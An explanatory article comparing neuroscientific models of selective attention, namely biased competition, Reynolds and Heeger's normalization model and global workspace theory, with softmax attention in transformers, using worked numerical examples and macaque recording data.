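# Biased competition, divisive normalization and softmax attention

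## Neurons, tokens and the global workspace

Selective attention is the ability to process some sensory information at the expense of the rest. Neuroscientists have explained it in two related ways. In 1995, Robert Desimone and John Duncan argued for biased competition, the theory that stimuli suppress one another's neural representations and that attention biases this competition towards relevant stimuli. In 2009, John Reynolds and David Heeger proposed that attention multiplies the input to neurons before divisive normalization, which divides each neuron's input strength, or drive, by a constant plus the pooled drive of a population.

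In machine learning, "attention" is an operation inside the transformer, the type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and that now underlies most large language models. Like divisive normalization, this operation, called softmax attention, divides the strength of each item by a sum over its competitors. The two operations may be similar because they share an origin, or because there may be few convenient ways to represent competition mathematically. Softmax attention also invites comparison with global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in which pieces of information compete for access to a shared store.

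### What neurophysiologists measure

A neuron signals by producing brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. Much of the evidence on attention comes from macaque monkeys. An experimenter places a fine electrode beside a single neuron, shows the animal patterns on a screen, and counts the spikes while the animal attends to one pattern or another.

A visual neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual field, and the features in it, that can drive the neuron. Modellers usually give receptive fields soft edges. The model neurons in *Differing effects of attention in single-units and populations* each have a preferred position and orientation, and the drive declines smoothly as a stimulus departs from either. A striped patch tilted 60 degrees away from the preferred orientation still supplies about 61 per cent of the maximum drive. The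 tuning for position has a width of 0.75 degrees of visual angle, based on measurements of human visual cortex; for comparison, a thumb at arm's length covers roughly 2 degrees.

Stimulus contrast is the difference between the light and dark parts of a pattern relative to its overall brightness. For stripes, the usual measure is the difference between the highest and lowest luminance divided by their sum. Stripes with luminances of 60 and 40 units have a contrast of 20 per cent, and a uniform grey field has a contrast of zero. A typical visual neuron fires faster as contrast rises, until the rate levels off. Physiologists call this relationship between contrast and firing rate the contrast-response function.

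Four areas of the visual cortex matter for what follows:

- V1, the primary visual cortex at the back of the brain, is the first cortical stage of vision, and its neurons respond to edges and stripes in a small patch of the visual field.
- V4 lies further along the pathway that serves object recognition, and many of its neurons respond to shape and colour over receptive fields several times wider than those in V1.
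- MT, the middle temporal area, contains neurons that respond to motion in a particular direction.
- IT, the inferotemporal cortex, comes near the end of the object pathway, and its neurons respond to complex forms such as faces across a large part of the visual field.

The growth in receptive-field size matters for attention because a V1 neuron seldom has two separate objects in its receptive field, while an IT neuron often has several. The IT neuron's single firing rate then has to reflect either a mixture of the objects or one of them at the expense of the others.

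### One attention head, step by step

A transformer processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in the original model). This vector has to change with context. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired, or because "it" was too wide. The pronoun refers to the chicken in the first case and to the road in the second. A model that works from left to right processes "it" before it reaches "tired" or "wide", so a sensible vector for "it" at that point would draw on both nouns.

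An attention head is the component that does this mixing. It contains three matrices, whose entries the model learns in training, and it multiplies each token's vector by all three to get three shorter vectors:

- The query represents the current token, the one whose vector the head is updating, for the purpose of comparison.
- The key represents a token as a candidate, and the head compares the query with it.
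- The value is the content that a candidate contributes to the result.

For the token "it", the head first takes the dot product of the query with each key: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is one number per candidate, which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The head then divides each number by √d_k, the square root of the number of entries in a key. The scaled score is the logit. (Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, use the fuller term "attention logit", which avoids confusion with the scores that a language model assigns to possible next words.) Softmax turns the logits into weights. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit, and divides each result by the total. If s_j is the logit of candidate j,

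weight of candidate j = exp(s_j) / Σ_m exp(s_m)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all candidates, including j itself. Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the products. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole computation, for all tokens at once, as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values.

Suppose "it" has only three candidates, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. A value is a vector, but the head treats each entry the same way, so one entry is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let that entry be 10, 0 and 5 for the three candidates.

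| Candidate | Logit | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 10 | 6.65 |
| road | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.00 |
| because | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Total | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | 7.10 |

The output is about 7.1. "Chicken" contributes 6.65 of that, but the weight on the other two candidates pulls the result down from 10.

If the logit for "road" rises from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the output falls to 5.0. "Chicken" has lost almost a third of its weight although its match with the query has not changed. This is what Bae and colleagues mean when they say softmax induces competition among tokens. They also point out a drawback, which is that a head cannot lower all the weights together because they must sum to one. Three equally poor candidates with logits of −5 each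 receive a third of the weight, as do three equally good ones with logits of 5.

The division by √d_k determines how lopsided the competition is. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has mean 0 and variance d_k. The keys in the original model have 64 entries, so typical dot products would be about 8 in size, and dividing by √64 = 8 brings them back to about 1. Without the division, the logits in the example would be 16, 8 and 0, and "chicken" would take more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. This would also hinder training, because a model learns by small adjustments in proportion to a gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each number inside it. A softmax weight w changes with its own logit at the rate w(1 − w), which is 0.22 for "chicken" in the table but about 0.0003 without scaling, so the adjustments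 that depend on it would be very small. Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that small gradients explained why unscaled dot products had done worse than another scoring method when keys were long.

A transformer runs many such heads. The original model has eight in each attention layer, each with its own three matrices, so the same token can draw mainly on "chicken" in one head and on "road" in another. The layer joins the eight outputs end to end, converts them back to a vector of 512 entries and adds that to the token's existing vector. It does this for all tokens in parallel. In models that generate text from left to right, the heads set the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. According to Jurafsky and Martin, language models have from 12 to 96 or more layers.

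### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988, concerns conscious access, the condition in which a person can report a piece of information, remember it or act on it. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021) traces the term to artificial intelligence, where it referred to a fleeting memory that let large collections of specialised programs solve problems together. On this theory, the brain also consists of many specialised systems, such as those for recognising faces or for orientation in space, which work in parallel and without consciousness. These systems compete for entry to the workspace that connects them, which has a very limited capacity, and only one coalition of them can place its content there at a time. The workspace then broadcasts that content to all the other systems, and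 Baars's central claim is that contents become conscious only through this wide availability. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and a colleague proposed a neuronal version of the theory, which *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) reviews. Their workspace is a network of neurons whose long fibres link distant areas of the cortex, and the prefrontal cortex plays an important role in it. Content enters the workspace through ignition, a sudden, self-sustaining rise of activity in the workspace neurons that code for it, while the network inhibits the other workspace neurons.

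This theory distinguishes attention from conscious access. In *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a lecture course at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) treats attention as necessary for conscious access but not sufficient. He describes a pyramid of selection processes in the brain, of which only the last controls entry to the workspace. The lower levels can operate on stimuli that a person never consciously sees. He cites a 2002 experiment by Naccache, Blandin and himself, in which attention altered subliminal priming, the effect of an unseen stimulus on the response to a later one.

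### How close a match, and a match with what?

Softmax attention and divisive normalization both divide an item's own strength by a sum that includes its rivals. But softmax exponentiates its scores, and the normalization formula has a constant in the denominator that ordinary softmax lacks. Their outputs also differ, since a normalized neuron produces a firing rate, whereas an attention head uses its weights to average the values. This leaves the mathematical question of how many of these differences disappear in a direct comparison of the equations, and whether the rest change the system's behaviour or only the notation.

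Even a perfect match between softmax attention and normalization might show little about a workspace. Researchers study normalization in V1, among other places, and *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* notes that it has been used to explain neurons at several stages of sensory processing and in very different animals. Early perceptual processing can also proceed normally without awareness. Mashour and colleagues report that the first 200 milliseconds of brain activity can be fully intact on trials in which a person does not consciously perceive the stimulus. A transformer that reproduced normalization exactly might therefore resemble only the gain control of early vision, which adjusts sensitivity to keep responses within a usable range.

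However, anatomy does not settle the matter, because workspace theorists do not exclude V1 from conscious contents. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, saw no fundamental reason why signals from higher areas could not recruit V1, for instance during mental imagery or the perception of fine detail. Baars and colleagues suggest that the conscious sight of a single star on a dark night plausibly emerges in V1. Both groups focus on whether selected information enters a store with very limited capacity, and whether the specialised systems across the brain can then all use it.

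## Biased competition and the recordings behind it

*Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention* (Desimone and Duncan, 1995) starts from experiments on people. In a typical one, an array of black and white letters flashes on a screen, too briefly for the eyes to move, and the subject reports only the black letters. People are much less likely to report a given black letter when the array contains two other black ones, so they have a limited capacity for processing what they see. But extra white letters may make no difference to accuracy, so people can also be selective, and the letters they ignore need not use up this capacity.

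Desimone and Duncan explained both results by biased competition, in which objects compete for processing and for control of behaviour. They drew on earlier models of the same kind by Walley and Weiden (1973) and Harter and Aine (1984).

Further experiments suggest that the main limit lies in taking objects in, rather than in remembering them or responding. Two objects stop interfering with each other if they appear about a second apart, although the subject still has to remember both and give both answers at the end. The interference is about the same whether the objects are close together or far apart, at least in an otherwise empty display. It depends instead on the number of objects. Under simple conditions, people can report two properties of one object, such as its orientation and contrast, as easily as one property. They do worse with properties of two different objects, even if the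 objects overlap.

### Receptive fields as a limited resource

If the brain could analyse the whole visual field in parallel, objects would compete only for control of the body, because the eyes can move to only one place at a time. Desimone and Duncan attributed the earlier competition, during visual processing, to receptive fields in the ventral stream, the object pathway from V1 to IT. Near the centre of gaze, receptive fields are typically about 0.2 degrees wide in V1, 3 degrees in V4, 6 degrees in TEO (the rear part of IT) and 25 degrees in TE (the front part). Large receptive fields may help the brain recognise an object wherever its image falls on the retina, but they also make each neuron's response ambiguous. If a colour-sensitive IT neuron simply added up the light across its receptive field, one red object might produce the same firing rate as two yellow ones or three green ones.

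Despite this ambiguity, the ventral stream can process more than one object at a time. Neighbouring neurons in V4 and TEO have different but overlapping receptive fields, so a group of them carries some information about where each feature is. Many IT neurons also respond more strongly at some positions than at others. However, each object added to a receptive field reduces the information available about the rest.

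### Bottom-up bias and the attentional template

Some of the bias in the competition comes from the stimuli themselves. People quickly find an item that differs from an otherwise uniform array, and large, bright, fast-moving or suddenly appearing objects also have an advantage. One likely mechanism is suppression from outside the receptive field. A neuron in MT that responds to vertical motion may stop responding if the same motion also fills a large area around its receptive field, but it keeps responding to an isolated moving object. Novelty is another source of bottom-up bias. In the front part of IT, up to a third of neurons respond less to a picture as a monkey becomes familiar with it, so new pictures produce a stronger signal.

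An animal also needs to find things that are not conspicuous. To explain how it does this, Desimone and Duncan took the term "attentional template" from earlier work by Duncan and Glyn Humphreys. The template is a short-term description of the information a task requires, and inputs that match it gain an advantage in the visual cortex. It can specify any property, including shape, colour and location. Desimone and Duncan regarded it as one aspect of working memory.

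The template explains why some searches are harder than others. Suppose a person is looking for a large, white, vertical bar. The search is much harder if each of the other bars shares two of these properties with the target than if each shares only one. According to the theory, a similar bar partly matches the template and receives some of the same bias, so each such bar reduces the target's advantage. Each additional item typically adds about 50 milliseconds to a hard search but may add almost no time to an easy one.

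### Competition without a spotlight

Desimone and Duncan described attention as an emergent property of many competitive interactions, rather than the work of one system that selects for the rest of the visual system. On their account, a cue about location is only one kind of template. They contrasted this theory with the standard view of attention as a mental spotlight, in which a system of brain areas enhances processing at one location and moves to the next after about 50 milliseconds. On the standard view, the spotlight also joins the separate features, such as colour and shape, of the object it falls on.

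The effects of brain damage fit this description fairly well. Damage to one side of the brain often causes neglect, in which a patient disregards objects on the opposite side of space. In a related condition, extinction, an object on the unimpaired side makes the neglect worse. This suggests that objects on the affected side have become weak competitors, since a loss of vision would not depend on what appears elsewhere. If so, damage to both sides might restore the balance. In one experiment, monkeys with damage to the parietal cortex of one hemisphere tended to look towards the side of the damage when stimuli appeared on both sides, and equivalent damage to the other hemisphere corrected this tendency.

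Desimone and his colleagues ran a related experiment on the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain with connections to V4 and IT. They chemically deactivated part of it on one side in monkeys that had to judge the colour of a target in the opposite half of the visual field. The monkeys judged the colour normally unless a distractor appeared in the unaffected half. Moving the distractor into the same half as the target greatly reduced the impairment, presumably because both stimuli were then at the same disadvantage. If the pulvinar had supplied the signal that filters out distractors, a distractor near the target should have increased the impairment. However, neglect follows damage to so many structures that these results are weak evidence about where the top-down bias originates.

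### Two stimuli in one receptive field

More direct evidence comes from recordings of single neurons. In 1985 Moran and Desimone trained monkeys to attend to stimuli at one location and ignore stimuli at another. When both locations were inside the receptive field of a neuron in V4 or IT, the response to the ignored stimulus fell sharply, as if the receptive field had shrunk around the attended stimulus. When one location was outside the receptive field, attention no longer affected the response. A theory of competition would predict this, because the two stimuli were no longer competing for the same neuron.

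Attention had no effect in V1 either, but Moran and Desimone could not run the critical comparison there because the receptive fields were too small to hold both stimuli. The experiment also did not settle the argument with the spotlight view. Sereno (1990), in *Commentary on Moran and Desimone's 'spotlight in V4'*, called the results ambiguous and noted that many researchers had cited the experiment in support of a spotlight.

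Later studies used the same basic method, which Desimone reviewed in *Visual attention mediated by biased competition in extrastriate visual cortex* (1998). The experimenter first finds a "good" stimulus, which makes the neuron fire strongly when shown alone, and a "poor" stimulus, which produces little or no response, and then shows the two together. The display is the same whichever stimulus the monkey attends to, so a difference in firing between the two conditions must come from the monkey's task.

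In 1997, Luck, Chelazzi and colleagues used this method in V4 and in V2, the next area after V1 in the ventral stream. In V4 neurons that showed an effect of attention, the response to a pair averaged 63 per cent higher when the monkey attended to the good stimulus than when it attended to the poor one. They also found a possible trace of the template. In 26 V4 neurons, firing was higher when the monkey attended to a location inside the receptive field, even before a stimulus had appeared there. The increase was larger for a location near the most sensitive part of the receptive field than for one further away, so the signal causing it must have been spatially more precise than the receptive field. This precision matters because a bias that favoured everything in the receptive field equally could not separate two stimuli inside it.

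In 1998, Sabine Kastner and colleagues looked for similar suppression in people using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. They showed four pictures in one part of the visual field, either together or one after another. The signal from V4 was weaker when the pictures appeared together, and attending to one of them reduced this difference. The method pools the activity of many neurons, so it can detect suppression but can't show which picture a given neuron responds to.

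### The time course of a search

The monkeys in these experiments knew in advance where to attend, but those in Chelazzi and colleagues' experiments (1993, 1998) knew only what to look for. A cue picture appeared briefly at the centre of gaze. After a blank-screen delay of 1.5 or 3 seconds, an array of up to five pictures appeared away from the centre, and the monkey had to move its eyes to the one that matched the cue. The target's position varied at random. The 1993 paper reported the average response of 22 IT neurons, and the 1998 paper reported the average response of 88.

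During the delay, most neurons fired faster if the cue had been their good stimulus. The difference disappeared when the monkeys saw the same pictures without having to search, so it was not a lingering response to the picture. Desimone and Duncan suggested that the extra firing could be the neural counterpart of the template.

The response to the array was strong at first, whether the target was the good stimulus or the poor one. About 170 milliseconds after the array appeared, the average responses in the larger sample diverged. Firing stayed high when the good stimulus was the target, but it dropped over roughly the next 100 milliseconds when the target was the poor stimulus, even though the good stimulus was still inside the receptive field. The eyes moved about 300 milliseconds after the array appeared, so selection in IT came early enough to guide the movement.

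When neither picture was the target, the neurons responded less to a good and a poor stimulus together than to the good one alone. By the time of the eye movement, selecting the good stimulus as the target had removed this suppression, and the neurons fired about as fast as if the poor stimulus were absent. Selecting the poor stimulus had reduced the response almost to the level for that stimulus alone. A mechanism that only enhanced responses could not explain this drop.

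The effect depended on the positions of the pictures. When the two lay on opposite sides of the vertical midline, the one on the side opposite the recorded hemisphere dominated the response, largely regardless of which was the target. Desimone inferred that connections crossing between the hemispheres are at a great competitive disadvantage. Selection by location can work faster than selection by appearance. In V4, Luck and colleagues found effects of spatial attention from the start of the response, about 50 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared.

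### Averages rather than sums

In *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4* (1999), Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone measured competition between stimuli first without attention and then with it. In their first experiment, a monkey looked at a fixation spot while coloured bars that were irrelevant to its task appeared elsewhere. For each of 18 V4 neurons, one bar served as a fixed reference. A second bar, the probe, was one of 16 bars in different colours and orientations, and it appeared either alone or with the reference.

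One neuron fired at 11.8 spikes per second for its reference bar alone. Adding a yellow bar, which by itself produced only 4.5 spikes per second, reduced the response to 5.3. Adding a green bar, which by itself produced 17.8, raised it to 13.8. Both results lie between the responses to the two bars alone, whereas a neuron that added its inputs would have fired faster for any pair than for either bar. Reynolds and colleagues summarised this pattern, apart from a small constant, as a weighted average:

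response to pair = w × (response to probe) + (1 − w) × (response to reference)

For this neuron, w was 0.67, so the probes had about twice the influence of the reference, although 13 of the 16 produced a weaker response than the reference did. A stimulus's influence over the response to a pair is therefore separate from how strongly it drives the neuron. Across the 18 neurons, 83 probes significantly changed the response to the reference, and 86 per cent of these changes were towards the response to the probe alone, as the rule predicts.

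The second experiment recorded from 158 neurons in three monkeys, of which 124 gave usable responses. The monkeys watched for a diamond-shaped target at one location, either inside the receptive field or on the other side of the screen. The table gives w, the weight of the probe, for all stimulus pairs and for those where attention had a statistically significant effect.

| Stimulus pairs | Attending elsewhere | Attending to probe | Attending to reference |
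|---|---|---|---|
| V2, all | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| V4, all | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| V2, significant effects only | 0.47 or 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| V4, significant effects only | 0.49 or 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.21 |

(The lower rows have two values for attending elsewhere because different pairs passed the test for attention to the probe and for attention to the reference.)

Without attention, the two stimuli have about equal influence on average, and attention shifts the balance towards the attended one. The lower rows show larger shifts, but they include fewer than half of the pairs, chosen because attention affected them. The rows for all pairs are therefore a better guide to a typical neuron, and in those rows the ignored stimulus keeps between a quarter and a third of the influence. In about a quarter of the pairs, the probe changed the response to the reference, but attending to the reference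 had no significant effect.

### The 1999 model

Reynolds and colleagues also expressed biased competition as an equation. In their model, each stimulus activates its own group of input neurons, and each group both excites and inhibits the neuron under study. If x₁ and x₂ are the activities of the two groups, w⁺ stands for an excitatory weight and w⁻ for an inhibitory one, the total excitation and inhibition are

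E = x₁w₁⁺ + x₂w₂⁺
I = x₁w₁⁻ + x₂w₂⁻

The neuron's firing rate y then changes over time according to an equation that Stephen Grossberg had introduced in 1973:

dy/dt = (B − y)E − yI − Ay

B is the neuron's maximum rate. Excitation pushes the rate up, but by less and less as y approaches B. Inhibition pulls the rate down in proportion to y, so it can never make the rate negative. The last term is a passive decay, which returns the neuron to silence when there is no input. The rate stops changing when dy/dt is zero, that is, when BE = y(E + I + A), which gives

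y = BE / (E + I + A)

Attention multiplies all the weights from the attended stimulus, both excitatory and inhibitory, by the same factor. Reynolds and colleagues used a factor of 5.

As an example, suppose B = 1 and A = 0.1, and each input has an activity of 1 when its stimulus is present. The excitatory and inhibitory weights are 1 and 0 for the preferred stimulus, and 0.2 and 0.8 for the poor stimulus.

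| Stimuli | Attention | E | I | Response y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred alone | elsewhere | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.91 |
| Poor alone | elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Pair | elsewhere | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Pair | preferred | 5.2 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Pair | poor | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| Preferred alone | preferred | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.98 |
| Poor alone | poor | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.20 |

The poor stimulus slightly excites the neuron, but adding it to the preferred one lowers the response from 0.91 to 0.57 because it brings more inhibition than excitation. Attending to the poor stimulus lowers the response to the pair further, to 0.33, but slightly raises the response to the poor stimulus alone, from 0.18 to 0.20. A single mechanism thus accounts for two sets of findings that had seemed to conflict. Attention had produced small increases or none in experiments with one stimulus in the receptive field, and large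 changes in either direction in experiments with two.

The small increases depend on the decay constant A. If A were zero, multiplying E and I by the same factor would leave the response to a single stimulus unchanged. The response also barely changes when the inputs are much larger than A, so the model implies that attention should have little effect on a response that has already levelled off.

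Reynolds and colleagues simulated 100 neurons with random weights and A = 0.2. The weight of the probe was 0.52 without attention, 0.78 with attention to the probe and 0.18 with attention to the reference. These values are close to the recordings in which attention had a significant effect, but the shift is larger than the one recorded across all the pairs. The agreement is a weak test of the model because the factor of 5 determines the size of the shift. Experiments with a single attended stimulus provide a somewhat better test. With the same settings, the model gives an average increase of 17.5 per cent, and Spitzer, Desimone and Moran had measured 18 per cent in V4 in 1988, though only when the monkey's task was difficult.

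### Objections and replies

The early activity in IT during the search experiments, when neurons for all the pictures fire, might reflect a spotlight of attention moving from picture to picture too fast for the recordings to resolve. Desimone and Duncan accepted that the recordings could not conclusively exclude this, but argued that known memory mechanisms in IT explain the results without a spotlight. They also cited experiments on how long an object occupies attention. If a spotlight spends only a few dozen milliseconds on each object, two letters shown one after the other should soon stop interfering with each other. Duncan, Ward and Shapiro (1994) found that the interference lasted several hundred milliseconds. This counts against a fast spotlight, but some newer search models combine parallel and serial stages, and reaction times alone do not easily distinguish these models from competition.

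Brad Motter's recordings, published in 1993, were harder to reconcile with the theory. He found effects of attention in V1, V2 and V4 with one stimulus inside the receptive field and the others outside. Directing the monkey to a target reduced the neuron's response to it almost as often as it increased the response. Desimone and Duncan pointed out that these effects appeared only with many distractors, whereas Moran and Desimone had used one, so competition from outside the receptive field may have been stronger. Reynolds and colleagues made a similar suggestion. This explanation is plausible because stimuli outside a V4 neuron's receptive field can suppress or enhance its response, but Motter did not measure how the distractors affected the response without attention.

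Connor and colleagues (1996) interpreted attention in V4 as moving the receptive field. Their monkeys attended to one of several large rings just outside a neuron's receptive field, and the neuron usually responded most strongly to a probe inside the field when the probe was on the same side as the attended ring. Desimone replied that competition between the ring and the probe could make a receptive field appear to move. He left it as an empirical question whether this had happened.

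The results from MT were also inconsistent. Treue and Maunsell (1996) showed monkeys two dots moving in opposite directions within one receptive field, and the attended dot almost completely determined the neuron's response. Groh and colleagues, using a different task and stimuli, did not find strong effects of attention in the same area. Desimone suggested that the effects in a given area may depend on the task or the stimuli. That may be right, but without a rule for which tasks produce strong effects, it makes the theory harder to refute.

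### What the theory leaves open

In 1995, Desimone and Duncan described two possible circuit designs for biased competition, one that switches some of a neuron's inputs on or off and another that determines which neurons in a population may fire, but they thought the data were insufficient to choose between them. The 1999 equation did not settle the question. Reynolds and colleagues presented it to show that biased competition can reproduce the measurements, and they named rival models that rely on inhibition between neighbouring neurons or on neurons firing in synchrony. They used only the final, steady response, so the simulations do not explain why selection in IT takes 170 milliseconds.

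The origin of the top-down bias was also uncertain. Desimone favoured the prefrontal cortex, where some neurons keep firing for a remembered object or place, but he wrote in 1998 that the definitive experiments had not yet been done. Moore (2003) later pointed to evidence of a causal link between the frontal control of eye movements and visual selection without eye movements.

The theory does not specify how sharply the competition ends, which is its most important gap for a comparison with softmax. Both a weighted average and a winner-take-all network can count as biased competition. In the 1999 equation, increasing the attention factor reduces the influence of the ignored stimulus only gradually. In the worked example, attending to the poor stimulus gives a response to the pair of 0.33 with a factor of 5 and 0.22 with a factor of 50. The response approaches 0.20, the value for the attended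 poor stimulus alone, without reaching it. In the search recordings in IT, the response came closer to depending on the target alone. Ferrera and Lisberger studied how monkeys choose a moving target to follow with their eyes, and used a winner-take-all network with a top-down bias, in which one stimulus silences the other.

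## The normalization model of attention

Since the early 1990s, Heeger and others had used a division like the one in the 1999 equation to explain the responses of V1 neurons in experiments that did not involve attention. *The Normalization Model of Attention* (Reynolds and Heeger, 2009) combined this work with the 1999 model of attention.

### Dividing by the pool

In a common notation, the normalization equation that Heeger published in 1992 gives the response of neuron i as

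R_i = α E_iⁿ / (σⁿ + Σ_j E_jⁿ)

E_i is the neuron's drive (in the 1999 model, E stood for total excitation), and the sum runs over the drives of all neurons in the normalization pool. The semi-saturation constant σ keeps the response small when the input is weak and prevents division by zero when there is no input. The exponent n makes the response rise more steeply with the drive, and α sets the response's upper limit.

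When a single pattern appears on the screen, the drives of these neurons all grow in proportion to its contrast c. With suitable units, the equation reduces to a contrast-response function:

r(c) = α cⁿ / (cⁿ + σⁿ)

The response reaches half its maximum when c equals σ. If n = 2, σ = 0.2 and α = 1, the response is 0.20 at a contrast of 0.1, 0.50 at 0.2, 0.86 at 0.5 and 0.96 at 1. A pattern at a less suitable orientation has a lower α. With an α of 0.5, all four responses are half as large, and the neuron levels off near 0.5 although it can fire twice as fast. This agrees with recordings Albrecht and Hamilton published in 1982. If the neuron levelled off only because it had reached its maximum firing rate, both patterns would produce the same response at a high enough contrast.

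The equation also explains cross-orientation suppression. Superimposing perpendicular stripes on a V1 neuron's preferred stripes reduces its response, even if the perpendicular stripes produce no response by themselves. They drive other neurons in the pool, which increases the denominator. In the example, preferred stripes with a contrast of 0.5 give a response of 0.86. Adding perpendicular stripes at the same contrast reduces it to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.04) = 0.46.

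### The attention field

Reynolds and Heeger's model describes a population of neurons, each with its own receptive-field centre x and preferred orientation θ. The firing rate of each neuron is

R(x, θ) = | A(x, θ) E(x, θ) / (S(x, θ) + σ) |_T

where

S(x, θ) = s(x, θ) * [A(x, θ) E(x, θ)]

The terms have the following meanings:

- E is the drive that the stimulus supplies to each neuron.
- A is the attention field, the gain by which attention multiplies each drive. In the simplest case it is greater than 1 for neurons tuned to a small range of positions or orientations, and 1 for all others.
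- S is the suppression. The asterisk stands for convolution, which here amounts to a weighted average of the products A × E across the normalization pool.
- s contains the weights for this average, which add up to one.
- σ is the semi-saturation constant.
- T is a threshold. The neuron is silent if the result of the division is below T, and otherwise fires in proportion to the excess.

The pool extends well beyond the neuron's receptive field. In the simulations, the region of space that suppresses a neuron is four times as wide as the region that drives it. For neurons in V4, orientation tuning is 30 degrees wide for the drive and 180 degrees wide for the suppression. Enlarging a pattern can therefore add suppression without adding drive. Reynolds and Heeger used an exponent of 1 for simplicity, although they noted that fits to real recordings would need a higher one.

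The attention field can represent different ways of attending. When a monkey attends to a place, the field is narrow in space and the same for all orientations. When it attends to an orientation wherever it appears, the field is narrow in orientation and covers all positions. The field can also have several peaks when an animal attends to several places at once.

### Why attention comes before the division

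In 2005 Geoffrey Boynton had combined an attentional gain with normalization, but he applied the gain after the division, so attention could only scale the normalized response. For a neuron with n = 1 and σ = 0.2, the response is 0.33 at a contrast of 0.1 and 0.83 at a contrast of 1. A gain of 2 after the division doubles both responses, to 0.67 and 1.67. If the gain comes before the division, it also raises the suppression, so its effect depends on the contrast and on what else is driving the normalization pool.

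The difference is greater with two stimuli in the receptive field. Suppose each has a contrast of 1 and contributes equally to the pool, but only the preferred one drives the neuron. To keep the arithmetic simple, the pool in these examples sums the drives instead of averaging them. The response to the pair is 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.2) = 0.45. A gain of 2 on the preferred stimulus raises it to 2 / (2 + 1 + 0.2) = 0.63. The same gain on the non-preferred stimulus lowers it to 1 / (1 + 2 + 0.2) = 0.31, because only the denominator grows. Attention thus suppresses the response even though no gain is below 1. To produce such decreases, Boynton's model needed gains below 1 for neurons tuned to features far from the attended one.

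### From contrast gain to response gain

Physiologists had described two effects of attention on the contrast-response function. With contrast gain, attention has the same effect as raising the stimulus's contrast, so it makes little difference once the response has levelled off. With response gain, attention multiplies the response by the same factor at every contrast. Reynolds and Heeger showed that their equation approaches one or the other depending on the sizes of the stimulus and the attention field.

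First, suppose that the stimulus is small and the attention field is wide. Attention then multiplies every relevant drive by nearly the same gain g, in the numerator and in the pool:

r(c) = α gc / (gc + σ) = α c / (c + σ/g)

The second form follows from dividing the top and bottom by g. Attention replaces σ with σ/g, so a stimulus needs only 1/g of the contrast to produce the same response. The maximum response, α, does not change.

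Now suppose that the stimulus is large and the attention field covers only its centre. The surrounding part of the stimulus still contributes to the pool, but attention does not multiply it:

r(c) = α gc / (gc + βc + σ)

Here β is the weight of the surround, between 0 and 1. At high contrast σ becomes negligible, and the response levels off at α g / (g + β). This limit rises with g, so attention still has an effect when the response has saturated.

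The table gives the responses for α = 1, σ = 0.2 and β = 0.8, with g = 2 for the attended stimulus and g = 1 for the ignored one.

| Contrast | Wide field, ignored | Wide field, attended | Increase | Narrow field, ignored | Narrow field, attended | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.42 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.36 | 0.53 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 17% | 0.45 | 0.63 | 38% |
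| 1 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 9% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 33% |

With the wide field, the attended response at a contrast of 0.1 equals the ignored response at 0.2, as expected if attention doubles the effective contrast. With the narrow field, attention still raises the response by a third at full contrast. This is not pure response gain, because the increase declines from nearly 100 per cent at very low contrasts towards 29 per cent at very high ones. In this simplified formula, a gain of 2 cannot raise a fully saturated response by more than a third, even if β is 1. Reynolds and Heeger's full simulation comes closer to pure response gain.

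The two cases are the ends of a continuous range. In the simulations in *Differing effects of attention in single-units and populations*, increasing the ratio of the attention field's size to the stimulus drive's size from 0.1 to 10 moved a well-matched neuron from response gain to contrast gain.

### Three experiments that seemed to disagree

Reynolds and Heeger used this result to reconcile recordings that had supported different theories. In 2000 Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone recorded from V4 while monkeys attended either to striped patterns in the receptive field or to patterns on the other side of the screen. Attention affected 39 neurons, strongly at intermediate contrasts and modestly at high ones, which suggests contrast gain. Williford and Maunsell (2006) ran a similar experiment in V4. Attention increased firing by about 80 per cent at low contrasts and about 20 per cent at high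 ones, so neither contrast gain nor response gain fitted the data.

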